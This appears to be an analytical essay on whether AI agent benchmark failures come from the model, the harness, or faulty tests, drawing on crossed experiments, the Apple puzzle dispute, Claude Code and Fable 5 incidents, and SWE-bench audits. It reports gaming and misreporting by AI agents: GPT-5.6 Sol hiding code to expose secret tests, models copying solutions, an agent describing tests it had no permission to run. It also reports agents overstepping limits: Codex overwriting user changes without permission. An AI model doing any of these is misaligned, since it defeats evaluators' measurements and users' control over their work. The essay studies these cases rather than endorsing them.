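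The reversals are weaker evidence than they look. When three harnesses are used to rank two models, at least two of them must give the same order, so each pair of models can produce at most two reversals. The six reversals found in nine comparisons are therefore the most this experiment could have produced. But if each harness's ranking of the three models were random, all six would still appear about 47% of the time.

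Some of the gaps are also tiny. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved one. Each gap comes from a single task in one of the two runs, and the models tied in the other. Three of the six reversals depend on these two gaps. The first run has only three reversals, while the second has all six.

The main uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so running the same ones again would not remove it. The two runs never differed by more than one task for any combination, so the scores on these 100 tasks are fairly stable, but another 100 tasks might favour a different model. If two equally good models gave different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The largest gap between models in any one harness was 5 points, so this experiment can't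 reliably show which model is best in any of the harnesses, let alone that the order really changes.

The harness effect is much better supported. All three models improved from the minimal harness to the improved one and again from the improved one to the full one, gaining between 8.5 and 13 points overall. The three results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 100 tasks, but noise is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

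The ratio is also complicated because the interaction between model and harness counts towards both harness variance and model variance, as *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proved mathematically. This interaction is the variation that depends on the pairing, as when a harness suits one model better than another. A crossed design lets researchers separate it from consistent differences between models, consistent differences between harnesses, and variation between repeated runs.

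This method attributes about 87% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores to the harness, 9% to the interaction between harness and model, 3% to the model and 1% to repeated runs. About three quarters of the model variance in the ratio is therefore interaction, and some of that may be chance. The three models showed almost no difference in ability that was consistent across harnesses, so the harness had little to outweigh.

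Zhang and colleagues also go too far in treating error recovery as a property of the harness alone, one that does not improve with a better model. Switching from the improved to the full harness, which added most of the recovery features, raised GLM-5.1's score by nine points and Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5. Chance may explain some of that gap, but a harness can only report an error, and the model still has to respond correctly.

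### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well existing tests support claims about models and claims about whole systems. It analyses 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all of the attempts come from nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in more than one harness. The paper uses generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, where a pupil's mark can depend on the examiner and the choice of questions as well as on what the pupil knows. In this analysis, the model corresponds to the pupil and the harness roughly to the examiner.

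They define reliability as the share of variation that reflects the differences of interest:

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and, if the ranking is of models, new harnesses. A reliability near 0 means that the ranking says almost nothing about what would happen under other conditions. When the aim is to rank models, with *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the formula is

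*R*<sub>model</sub> = *V*<sub>model</sub> / (*V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>model×task</sub>/*t* + *V*<sub>model×harness</sub>/*h* + *V*<sub>rest</sub>/(*th*))

*V*<sub>model</sub> is the variance from consistent differences between models. *V*<sub>model×task</sub> reflects different models being better at different tasks, and averaging over more tasks reduces its effect. *V*<sub>model×harness</sub> reflects harnesses suiting some models better than others, and only averaging over more harnesses reduces its effect. *V*<sub>rest</sub> covers chance and anything specific to one model attempting one task in one harness. The formula leaves out any benefit a harness gives every model equally, because that doesn't change their order.

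When the aim is to rank whole systems, differences between harnesses are part of what the test is meant to detect. They move from the noise to the signal:

*R*<sub>system</sub> = *S* / (*S* + (*V*<sub>model×task</sub> + *V*<sub>harness×task</sub> + *V*<sub>rest</sub>)/*t*)

where *S* = *V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>harness</sub> + *V*<sub>model×harness</sub>. All the noise is now divided by the number of tasks, so a long enough test can rank systems as reliably as anyone wants.

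Suppose every variance is 1 except *V*<sub>rest</sub>, which is 3.3. With 50 tasks, the reliability for systems is 0.97. For models, it depends on the design:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability for ranking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.89 |

Using ten times as many tasks hardly makes the ranking of models more reliable, and even an unlimited number would raise its reliability only to 0.67. Adding eight harnesses helps much more and takes half as many attempts as adding 450 tasks. More tasks help little for the same reason that, after repeated failures in one faulty harness, further attempts there provide little evidence of whether the model is capable.

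The same pattern appears in the nine real benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well systems use websites, already had 300 tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise its reliability for ranking models only from 0.148 to 0.153.

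A leaderboard can therefore help people choose a product without reliably showing which company has the better model. Someone who reads a ranking of systems as a ranking of models mistakes differences between harnesses for differences in the models' abilities.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well model rankings agreed between harnesses. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, so on some tests the choice of harness barely changes the ranking.

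These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the data cover 13 models but only 14 pairings of a model with a harness, so only one model can have run in both harnesses. That is almost no evidence about whether harnesses suit some models better than others, so the estimate relies heavily on the statistical assumptions. A low reliability may mean that harnesses change how the models rank, or that the models haven't been tested in enough harnesses to tell.

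When Hardy and colleagues combined the nine benchmarks, they found a probability of about 50% that consistent differences between harnesses were larger than those between models. That fits the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the two are often comparable, but it doesn't support the idea that the harness usually matters much more. Hardy and colleagues did find an 84% probability that harnesses differed more than models in which tasks they helped with. Two harnesses can have the same average score but solve different problems, so a failure on one problem may be due to the harness even when its average score is just as good.

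### Studies that found small effects

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three established open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Changing the harness moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10.

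Token use varied far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens for each task solved and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was almost the same with MiniMax. OpenCode did not take many more turns, so each turn must have used many more tokens. Vats and Golev think part of the difference may come from how each harness counts tokens, but the difference is too large for most users to ignore.

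The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose mostly stopped when it was stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up its turns. With MiniMax, OpenCode ran out of time more often than OpenHands-SDK, and it never submitted a wrong solution with either model. Harnesses with equal pass rates can therefore be very different to work with, because someone using OpenHands-SDK has to check its answers more carefully.

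The study is too small to show that the harness had little effect on success. With Qwen, the 95% interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. With MiniMax, it runs from 18 points in OpenCode's favour to zero. Some of these results are consistent with real harness effects as large as those Zhang and colleagues found. For four of the six combinations, the paper's breakdown of failures also lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply, a difference of 2 or 4 points on 50 tasks.

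*SecProbe* (2026) tested whether coding agents can find and repair security flaws, using 353 tasks and two harnesses. The harness changed the scores but not the broad ranking of the models. Kimi K3 had the highest average score in both harnesses, with 76.4 in mini-SWE-agent and 75.1 in Terminus-2, while the lowest average for any combination of model and harness was 50.9. Every model had a higher average score in mini-SWE-agent, but several completely repaired more flaws in Terminus-2.

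Wang and colleagues found an effect between these extremes. They ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results. The same calculation on Zhang and colleagues' scores gives about 96%.

The effect also depended on the task. Gemma4 did much better in Codex than in ZeroClaw at finding facts in long patient histories (0.77 against 0.49, where 1 is a perfect score), but hardly better at clinical calculations (0.09 against 0.08). Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered. In those cases, a low score may reflect a failure to finish rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

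### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three, chosen for similar scores | Three, from minimal to elaborate | 100 programming problems | Harness moved scores 8.5 to 13 points, model 2.5 to 5 |
| Vats and Golev | Two | Three established ones with nearly identical instructions | 50 command-line tasks | Harness moved scores 0 to 8 points, model 4 to 10 |
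| *SecProbe* | Several, with widely spread scores | Two established ones | 353 security repairs | Broad ranking unchanged |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open models | Five products | 107 medical tasks | Harness and interaction explained about a quarter of the variation |

Most of these results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared similar models in very different harnesses, so the harness explained most of the variation. The models in *SecProbe* had widely spaced scores, and a change of a few points rarely reorders models that are 20 points apart. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions and the same guidance on how to work, which removed some of the usual differences between harnesses. Their harnesses were also mature products, while Zhang and colleagues built a minimal one that lacked features such products usually have.

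The harness's effect also depends on the task. A harness has little to do when a model answers one short question, but on a long task it controls what earlier information is available to the model at each step. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because a model has to learn the rules as it plays, and a harness that discards the model's reasoning keeps removing what it has learned. Differences between tasks don't fully explain the disagreement, since programming tasks with many steps produced both large and small effects. The smaller studies are also consistent with a wide range of effect sizes.

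There is therefore no general figure for how much of a result is due to the harness. A claim such as "the harness matters more than the model" is incomplete without the models, harnesses and tasks being compared. A company choosing between two leading models may reasonably expect to gain more from improving its harness than from switching models. But the same data don't show that a good harness can make a much weaker model equal to a leading one.

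The harness's share of the variation in scores also doesn't measure how much of the work it does. If every harness in a study lets the model edit files, that ability explains none of the differences between scores, even though no system could do the tasks without it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme example in a test of collecting trade data. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

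The grader was also at fault because it checked the form of the submission rather than whether the data were correct. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues left those steps to the model and graded the data against the right answers, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Either change alone would have left the result misleading. Before the changes, anyone who read the leaderboard as a test of models would have credited them with work that a script could do and missed large differences in what they could do by themselves.

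## What was found when disputed failures were traced to their cause?

Crossed experiments estimate how much the harness matters across many tasks, but they don't explain individual failures. In a few public disputes in 2025 and 2026, people traced the failure closely enough to check who had been right. Their findings included an impossible puzzle, a bug that deleted a model's reasoning, and tests that rejected correct code.

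### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that models trained to reason at length before answering fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. An answer counted as correct only if every move was right.

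Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related ordinary models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles the ordinary models did about as well or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the hardest puzzles, and giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not seem to help. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

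*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month and argued that the study could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens, the 15-disk solution runs to more than 300,000 tokens, more than any model in the study could write. The largest river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules.

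Both objections are sound, because a test is at fault if it gives a zero on an impossible puzzle or for an answer that could not fit in the reply. But they don't explain why the models also had trouble with the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose solution would take only about 10,000 tokens. An outside rerun of the test suggests one reason. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing all the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct general method, and then produced a wrong solution without working through it. This also explains why it wrote less reasoning on bigger puzzles. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, an answer given after the model has declined to work it out is hardly an attempt, so it is weak evidence that the model could not have solved the puzzle.

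The sudden drop to zero is also less mysterious than it looks. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is

*q*<sup>(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)</sup>

| Disks | Moves | *q* = 99% | *q* = 99.9% | *q* = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 1% | 36% | 90% |
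| 12 | 4,095 | Under 1% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 77% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without an error at eight disks but only a 2% chance at twelve, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Any model that sometimes makes mistakes will fail at some size, so a collapse is not evidence of a special limit on reasoning, and the size at which it happens is more informative.

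The critics' other main argument was that the same models could easily write a short program that solves the puzzle, so they succeed even with 15 disks if a program counts as an answer. This shows that the models knew the method, but they may only have remembered it, since it appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving the models the method made little difference. Both results suggest that the models' difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure by hand, not in knowing the procedure.

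Gary Marcus replied that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) ought to be able to write out the eight-disk solution reliably. That solution takes only 255 moves, so output limits would not explain a failure. The requirement is fair if AGI has to be a language model working alone, but much less obviously fair if it may use a computer. Failing to meet it would not show that a model cannot reason, since many people would also make a mistake in that many moves.

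The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the original, that these models could not reliably carry out a known procedure over hundreds or thousands of written steps, and that extra reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles but not on small ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uneven results also still need explaining. It could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings, even with a boat for two. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few river crossings in training. The *Comment* points out that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty, and a river crossing requires searching for moves, while a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Testing the model on an unfamiliar puzzle with an equally simple rule would help to separate these explanations. If it failed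 that too, its success with the tower probably came from memory.

The experiments used models from the first half of 2025, so they are poor evidence about what models can do now. Anyone who wants to test the broader claim on a newer model should set the puzzle size beforehand, because otherwise a critic can respond to any success by adding another disk.

### Complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Some blamed the model, but the fault could also have been in the software around it, or nothing may have changed and users were noticing ordinary bad luck. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

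On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

| In effect | What changed | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Faster but less careful work |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 to 20 April | New instructions limited the length of replies | Worse code |

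The first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium, was deliberate. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after users said they preferred better answers.

The second was a faulty attempt to save money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model could still see the files and keep working, but it increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness had hampered GPT-5.6 Sol in much the same way, although there the loss of reasoning was part of the design.

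The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's own staff, and finding the cause took over a week. Afterwards, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all the relevant repositories and asked them to review the faulty code. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug. Both had the complete context, so the result suggests a difference between the models, though it is only one bug.

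The third cause was an instruction from Anthropic that told the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran an ablation, removing lines of the instructions one at a time to measure the effect of each, with a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

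That comparison was especially useful because Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the new instructions. Someone who upgraded that day got a new model and a changed harness together and could not have told which caused a bad answer. The older model had the same drop, which showed that the instructions did harm by themselves.

Anthropic does not explicitly say whether the weights had changed, but it says that it never intentionally degrades its models and that its API and inference layer (the software that runs the trained network) were unaffected. All three changes were in products built on top of the models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were well founded but that "the models themselves were not to blame." If Anthropic's account is accurate, this seems right, and the programmers who noticed that the product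 had become worse were mistaken if they attributed this to a change in the model.

Anthropic's account does not show how many of the complaints these three changes explain. None was in effect between 11 and 15 April, so complaints about new sessions should have fallen in that period among people who had installed the fix, and then risen again. Anthropic does not give complaint counts that would test this. An audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls provides some outside evidence. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. That fits the first two changes well, but Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported.

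Kurmi (2026), in *Claude Code didn't get worse. The harness did*, argues more broadly that "the burden of proof flipped", so that anyone who says a model has got worse must now produce a prompt that gave a good answer last month and a bad one this month. Without such a prompt, he thinks the harness is more likely to be at fault. But if a prompt worked in Claude Code in February and failed in March, either the harness or the model could have changed. To tell which, the user would have to send the same full context straight to the model, without Claude Code, and compare the result with a saved one from before. Kurmi admits that one incident in the harness does not show that all complaints come from there, but it does not show that most do either.

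### Claude Fable 5's lower scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, when the US government put export controls on it. The model returned on 1 July, and its score on one set of programming tasks had dropped. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the results on APEX-SWE, a benchmark that Mercor runs itself:

| Tasks | June | July |
|---|---|---|
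| Debugging from production-style monitoring data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting software components | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE overall | About 65% | 54.8% |

The drop might have been due to chance, a change Anthropic made to the model while it was unavailable, or a new safety filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company had trained a filter to detect dangerous requests about computer security. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

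The pattern of scores fits well with the filter as the cause. Debugging tasks accounted for about nine-tenths of the loss. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work outside programming, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A weaker model would probably have lost points more evenly across tasks. A 19-point drop on one kind of task is unlikely to be due to chance, though Mercor does not give the number of debugging tasks.

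The filter explanation also makes a prediction that someone could check. Let *r* be the share of debugging attempts that the filter sent to Opus 4.8, and *s* the percentage of those that Opus 4.8 solved. If the rerouted tasks were no harder or easier than the rest, and nothing else changed,

50.33 = 69.67 × (1 − *r*) + *s* × *r*

To account for the whole drop, the filter must have interfered with about 28% of the debugging attempts if Opus 4.8 solved none of those affected. If Opus 4.8 matched its overall APEX-SWE score of 45.3% on them, the share rises to about 79%. Anthropic says users get a notice when the filter blocks a request, so a tester who kept the records should be able to count the blocked requests. Mercor attributes the loss to the filter but gives no count. The filter is the most likely cause, but nobody has shown that it was the only one.

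Such a filter makes it hard to say which model this score measures. Software outside Fable 5 sent some tasks to a different model, so the result of a rerouted task is not evidence about Fable 5, whether the task passed or failed. Evaluators had already met this problem in June, because the original version also had filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when evaluators counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those rerouted to it, for a combined 22.0%, which implies that the filter diverted about 15% of the tasks.

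The combined score measures the product, since customers get the filter too. The score without rerouted tasks is closer to a measure of the model, but it could mislead if the filter mostly removes the hardest or easiest tasks.

*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Fable 5 still led another programming benchmark a week after the return. It did especially well at designing and building new features, which agrees with Mercor's finding that the loss was mostly in debugging, but there is no June score on that benchmark for comparison. Later in the year Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it says has safeguards that produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. A better debugging score for Fable 5.1 would not prove that the filter caused the earlier drop, because the model also changed.

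### Programming tests that reject correct answers

Grading errors can look like a weakness in every model. In early 2026, strong models were still failing some of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those problems might have been too hard, or their tests might have been wrong.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 tries. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow: they required details of one solution and rejected others that worked. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never gave. Other tests were too wide and checked for things that were not part of the described task.

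A model marked as failing one of those 82 problems may have written good code. OpenAI describes the problems as extremely difficult or impossible, but if o3 solved one in some of its 64 tries, that problem was not impossible, and the inconsistent test results may still reflect inconsistent work. The audit found no serious fault in the other 56 problems, so o3's failures there remain evidence about o3 and whatever harness it ran in.

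OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified problems that had given o3 trouble, and found faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. Faulty problems are more likely to give a model trouble, so that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%, so a higher score would mean either that some were possible or that the model had learned the hidden details from somewhere.

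Including only problems that gave o3 trouble also makes the audit one-sided. It could find correct code that the tests rejected, but it was unlikely to find wrong code that the tests accepted, because o3 would rarely have had trouble with a problem whose tests were lax. OpenAI corrected for mistakes that lowered scores and did not look as hard for mistakes that raised them. By the rule of symmetry, someone who uses the audit to excuse failures should want a similar check of the successes.

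OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but a substantial share of its tasks also turned out to be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated later in 2026 that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An earlier independent audit of the whole set had estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved. The two audits may have used different standards.

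Some successes were also unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The benchmark could therefore count copied solutions as successes as well as correct solutions as failures. The 30% and 59.4% figures cannot be used to judge which benchmark is better, because the first is an estimate for a whole set of tasks and the second covers only a selection of difficult ones.

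Broken tests usually distort comparisons less than they distort scores. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points, and this is still evidence in favour of the new harness because both harnesses were tested on the same faulty tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the gain on the sound ones would have been about 13.6 points. But the comparison would be misleading if one harness made it easier to copy an old solution.

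OpenAI benefits when people believe that its models' failures were caused by faulty tests. But it also had a model near the top of both benchmarks, so it had something to lose by discrediting them. Whatever its motives, others can easily verify the faults by reading a problem's description and checking whether it mentions what the test requires.

### Bugs between the model and the harness

Unlike the cases above, some failures happen only when a certain output from the model meets a certain weakness in the harness, so it makes less sense to ask which part was at fault. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 such failures from public bug reports about two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI) and two toolkits for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI).

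One bug involved a commit message, the short note that programmers attach to a change in their code. The model put some words of the message in backticks, a common way of marking code. The harness, Gemini-CLI, passed the message to the command line, which treats text in backticks as a command to run, so the words disappeared. The message was sensible, and the harness would have handled most others correctly, but it is fairly clear that the harness should have allowed for backticks.

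Another bug is harder to attribute to the model or the harness alone. Codex let one copy of the model hand part of a job to a second copy. It gave the second copy the first one's whole history, followed by a note saying that the next message was its own task. The second copy ignored the note, acted as the manager, and started handing out work. The harness had supplied a confusing history, but the model had also failed to follow a clear instruction, and changing either might have prevented the failure.

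The same mistake by a model also had different consequences in different software. When a model gave a tool an argument the tool could not use, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI usually sent the error back to the model, which then got stuck repeating itself in 13 of 29 cases. CrewAI showed the user a raw error message in 5 of 7 cases. Users who saw only these symptoms would probably blame LangChain for the crash and the model for the repetition.

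The most common symptom, found in 108 of the 255 cases, was that the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. In one case, Codex shortened a long history and left out the edits the model had already made, so the model started planning from scratch. In another, an agent described in detail how it had tested a web page with tools it had no permission to use. In both cases, the final answer looked as if the agent had done poor or unnecessary work. The tool-call record and the text the model received would point to the harness in the first case and the model in the second.

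Chen and colleagues also recorded whom people blamed. In 168 reports, or 66%, users complained about the harness or wrote a fix for it. Developers merged a fix to the harness in 62 cases and explicitly blamed the model in 39. When Codex overwrote a user's changes without permission, the user suggested that it first check whether the file had changed. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". This reverses the usual pattern, in which a model's defenders blame the harness. The diagnosis may be sincere, but a developer who maintains the harness also has an interest in blaming the model.

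Direct disagreements were rarer than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. In just 19 cases, or 7%, developers blamed the model after users had blamed the harness or tried to fix it. Far more often, nobody settled the question. Developers took part in 116 discussions without saying clearly where the fix belonged, and stayed out of another 38. Users had written a fix for 114 reports, and developers accepted the fix in 43 of them.

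The labels depend on judgment, since the researchers had to infer the cause from incomplete reports. Two of them sorted the cases and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. The study is also weak evidence of how common such bugs are. The researchers started with 32,373 reports and kept 3,037 that described a relevant bug and had attracted enough discussion, and the 255 are 8.4% of those. Most of the others did not depend on what the model wrote, but this does not show that the harness causes most agent failures, because people post on these sites to report software faults and may not bother when they think the model gave a stupid answer.

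*When Agents Fail*, a later experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), offers a partial way to sort failures without reading every record. It distinguishes between failing a task and failing to finish properly. A run is valid if it ends normally and produces something the grader can assess, whether or not the answer is right. Two systems might both solve half their tasks, but one finishes every run and gets half of them wrong, while the other crashes in half its runs and gets the rest right. The first probably needs better answers, and the second needs to stop crashing.

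One study paired four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and recorded 52,168 attempts, including some extra tests. The harness in which a model scored best on tasks was not always the one in which it finished most reliably. Some pairings finished more often than the averages for their model and harness would suggest on one benchmark but could do worse than expected on another. A report that a model does not suit a harness may therefore be true only for one kind of task.

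Sorting failures this way does not by itself show what caused them. A model can cause a crash by calling a tool that does not exist, and a harness can cause a wrong answer by deleting part of the history. Most of the 108 silent errors would count as valid runs, even where the harness had lost the information the model needed.

### How typical are these cases?

These published causes are the ones people managed to find, and some causes are much easier to find than others. Engineers can undo recent changes to a harness one at a time and see whether the problem goes away. They can also read a test to check whether it is faulty. A limitation in a model usually has no line of code to remove, so an investigation that fails to find a bug may never be reported.

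The effect on the published record could be large. Suppose the model causes half of all disputed failures, and investigators find and publish the cause of 10% of those failures and 60% of the rest. Then 86% of the published causes would lie outside the model, although the true share is half. These rates are invented, but they show why we cannot use a list of postmortems to estimate how often the harness causes failures.

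Companies also choose what to publish, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had more to gain from finding these causes than from finding a limitation in a model, though that doesn't make their findings wrong. Anthropic could tell customers that it had found and fixed three faults in Claude Code. A report that the model had never been good enough would have been less welcome, and there would have been no quick fix. OpenAI had more reason to investigate why o3 failed certain problems than why it passed the others.

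Critics also choose which failures to examine, and they look most closely at severe, widely reported ones. Shojaee and colleagues drew wide attention because they reported a complete collapse. A study that found a slight weakness would have had fewer people reading it and checking it for impossible puzzles. Severe, widely reported failures may also be more likely than ordinary ones to have an unusual cause, such as a puzzle with no solution. Most failures aren't investigated this closely. The 116 bug reports in which developers joined the discussion but never said where the fix belonged are probably closer to the usual outcome.

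## What would settle whether a limitation is in the model?

A postmortem usually answers the question "What would have fixed it?" That helps whoever has to make the repair, but it may not show where the limitation was, because a failure can have more than one possible repair. Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks in two harnesses and solve this many:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
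| Model A | 30 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 |

Model A does badly in harness 1. One engineer moves it to harness 2, sees the score rise by 40 points, and blames the harness. Another keeps harness 1 but swaps in model B, sees the score rise by 30 points, and blames the model. Both experiments are sound, but each engineer has found only one of two changes that raise the score.

The two gains also overlap. Changing both parts raises the score from 30 to 75, a gain of 45 points, although the separate gains add up to 70. The difference of 25 points is the interaction between model and harness. The same figure comes from comparing what harness 2 does for each model:

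(70 − 30) − (75 − 60) = 25

One way to divide the 45 points is to make the changes in both orders and average the gain from each. If the model changes first, it adds 30 points and the harness then adds 15. If the harness changes first, it adds 40 and the model then adds 5.

Model: (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5

Harness: (40 + 15) / 2 = 27.5

These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), a paper about forecasting loan losses, uses them because the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

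Suppose that changing both the model and the harness solves exactly the tasks that at least one of the changes would solve by itself. Then, of the 70 tasks that model A failed in harness 1, only the new harness would fix 15, only the new model would fix 5, either would fix 25, and neither would fix the remaining 25. The Shapley values give each part the tasks that only it would fix, plus half of the 25 that either would fix. But those 25 tasks fail only when model A runs in harness 1, so splitting them equally is a convention and does not mean that the model caused half of those failures.

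The division also depends on which replacements someone happened to try. If model B had scored 70 in harness 1 instead of 60, the model and the harness would each have received 22.5 points, even though model A and both harnesses would be the same.

*CO-GRAFT* (2026) includes cases where credit for a gain is easy to divide among an agent's roles and cases where it is difficult. It tests a search agent with four roles, including reasoning and decision-making, in all 16 combinations of a model and a further-trained version of it. For one small model, using the further-trained version only for reasoning added 18.8 points, close to the Shapley value of 20.6 for reasoning. In another case, the gain credited to reasoning appeared only when the further-trained version also made the decisions, so the Shapley value was a poor guide to the effect of changing reasoning alone.

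### Fixing the rules before the test

People can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing beforehand on the exact model version, the budget, the class of harnesses and the scoring rule. Then neither side can wait for the results and choose the test conditions that favor it.

The scoring rule can matter enormously. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

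| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
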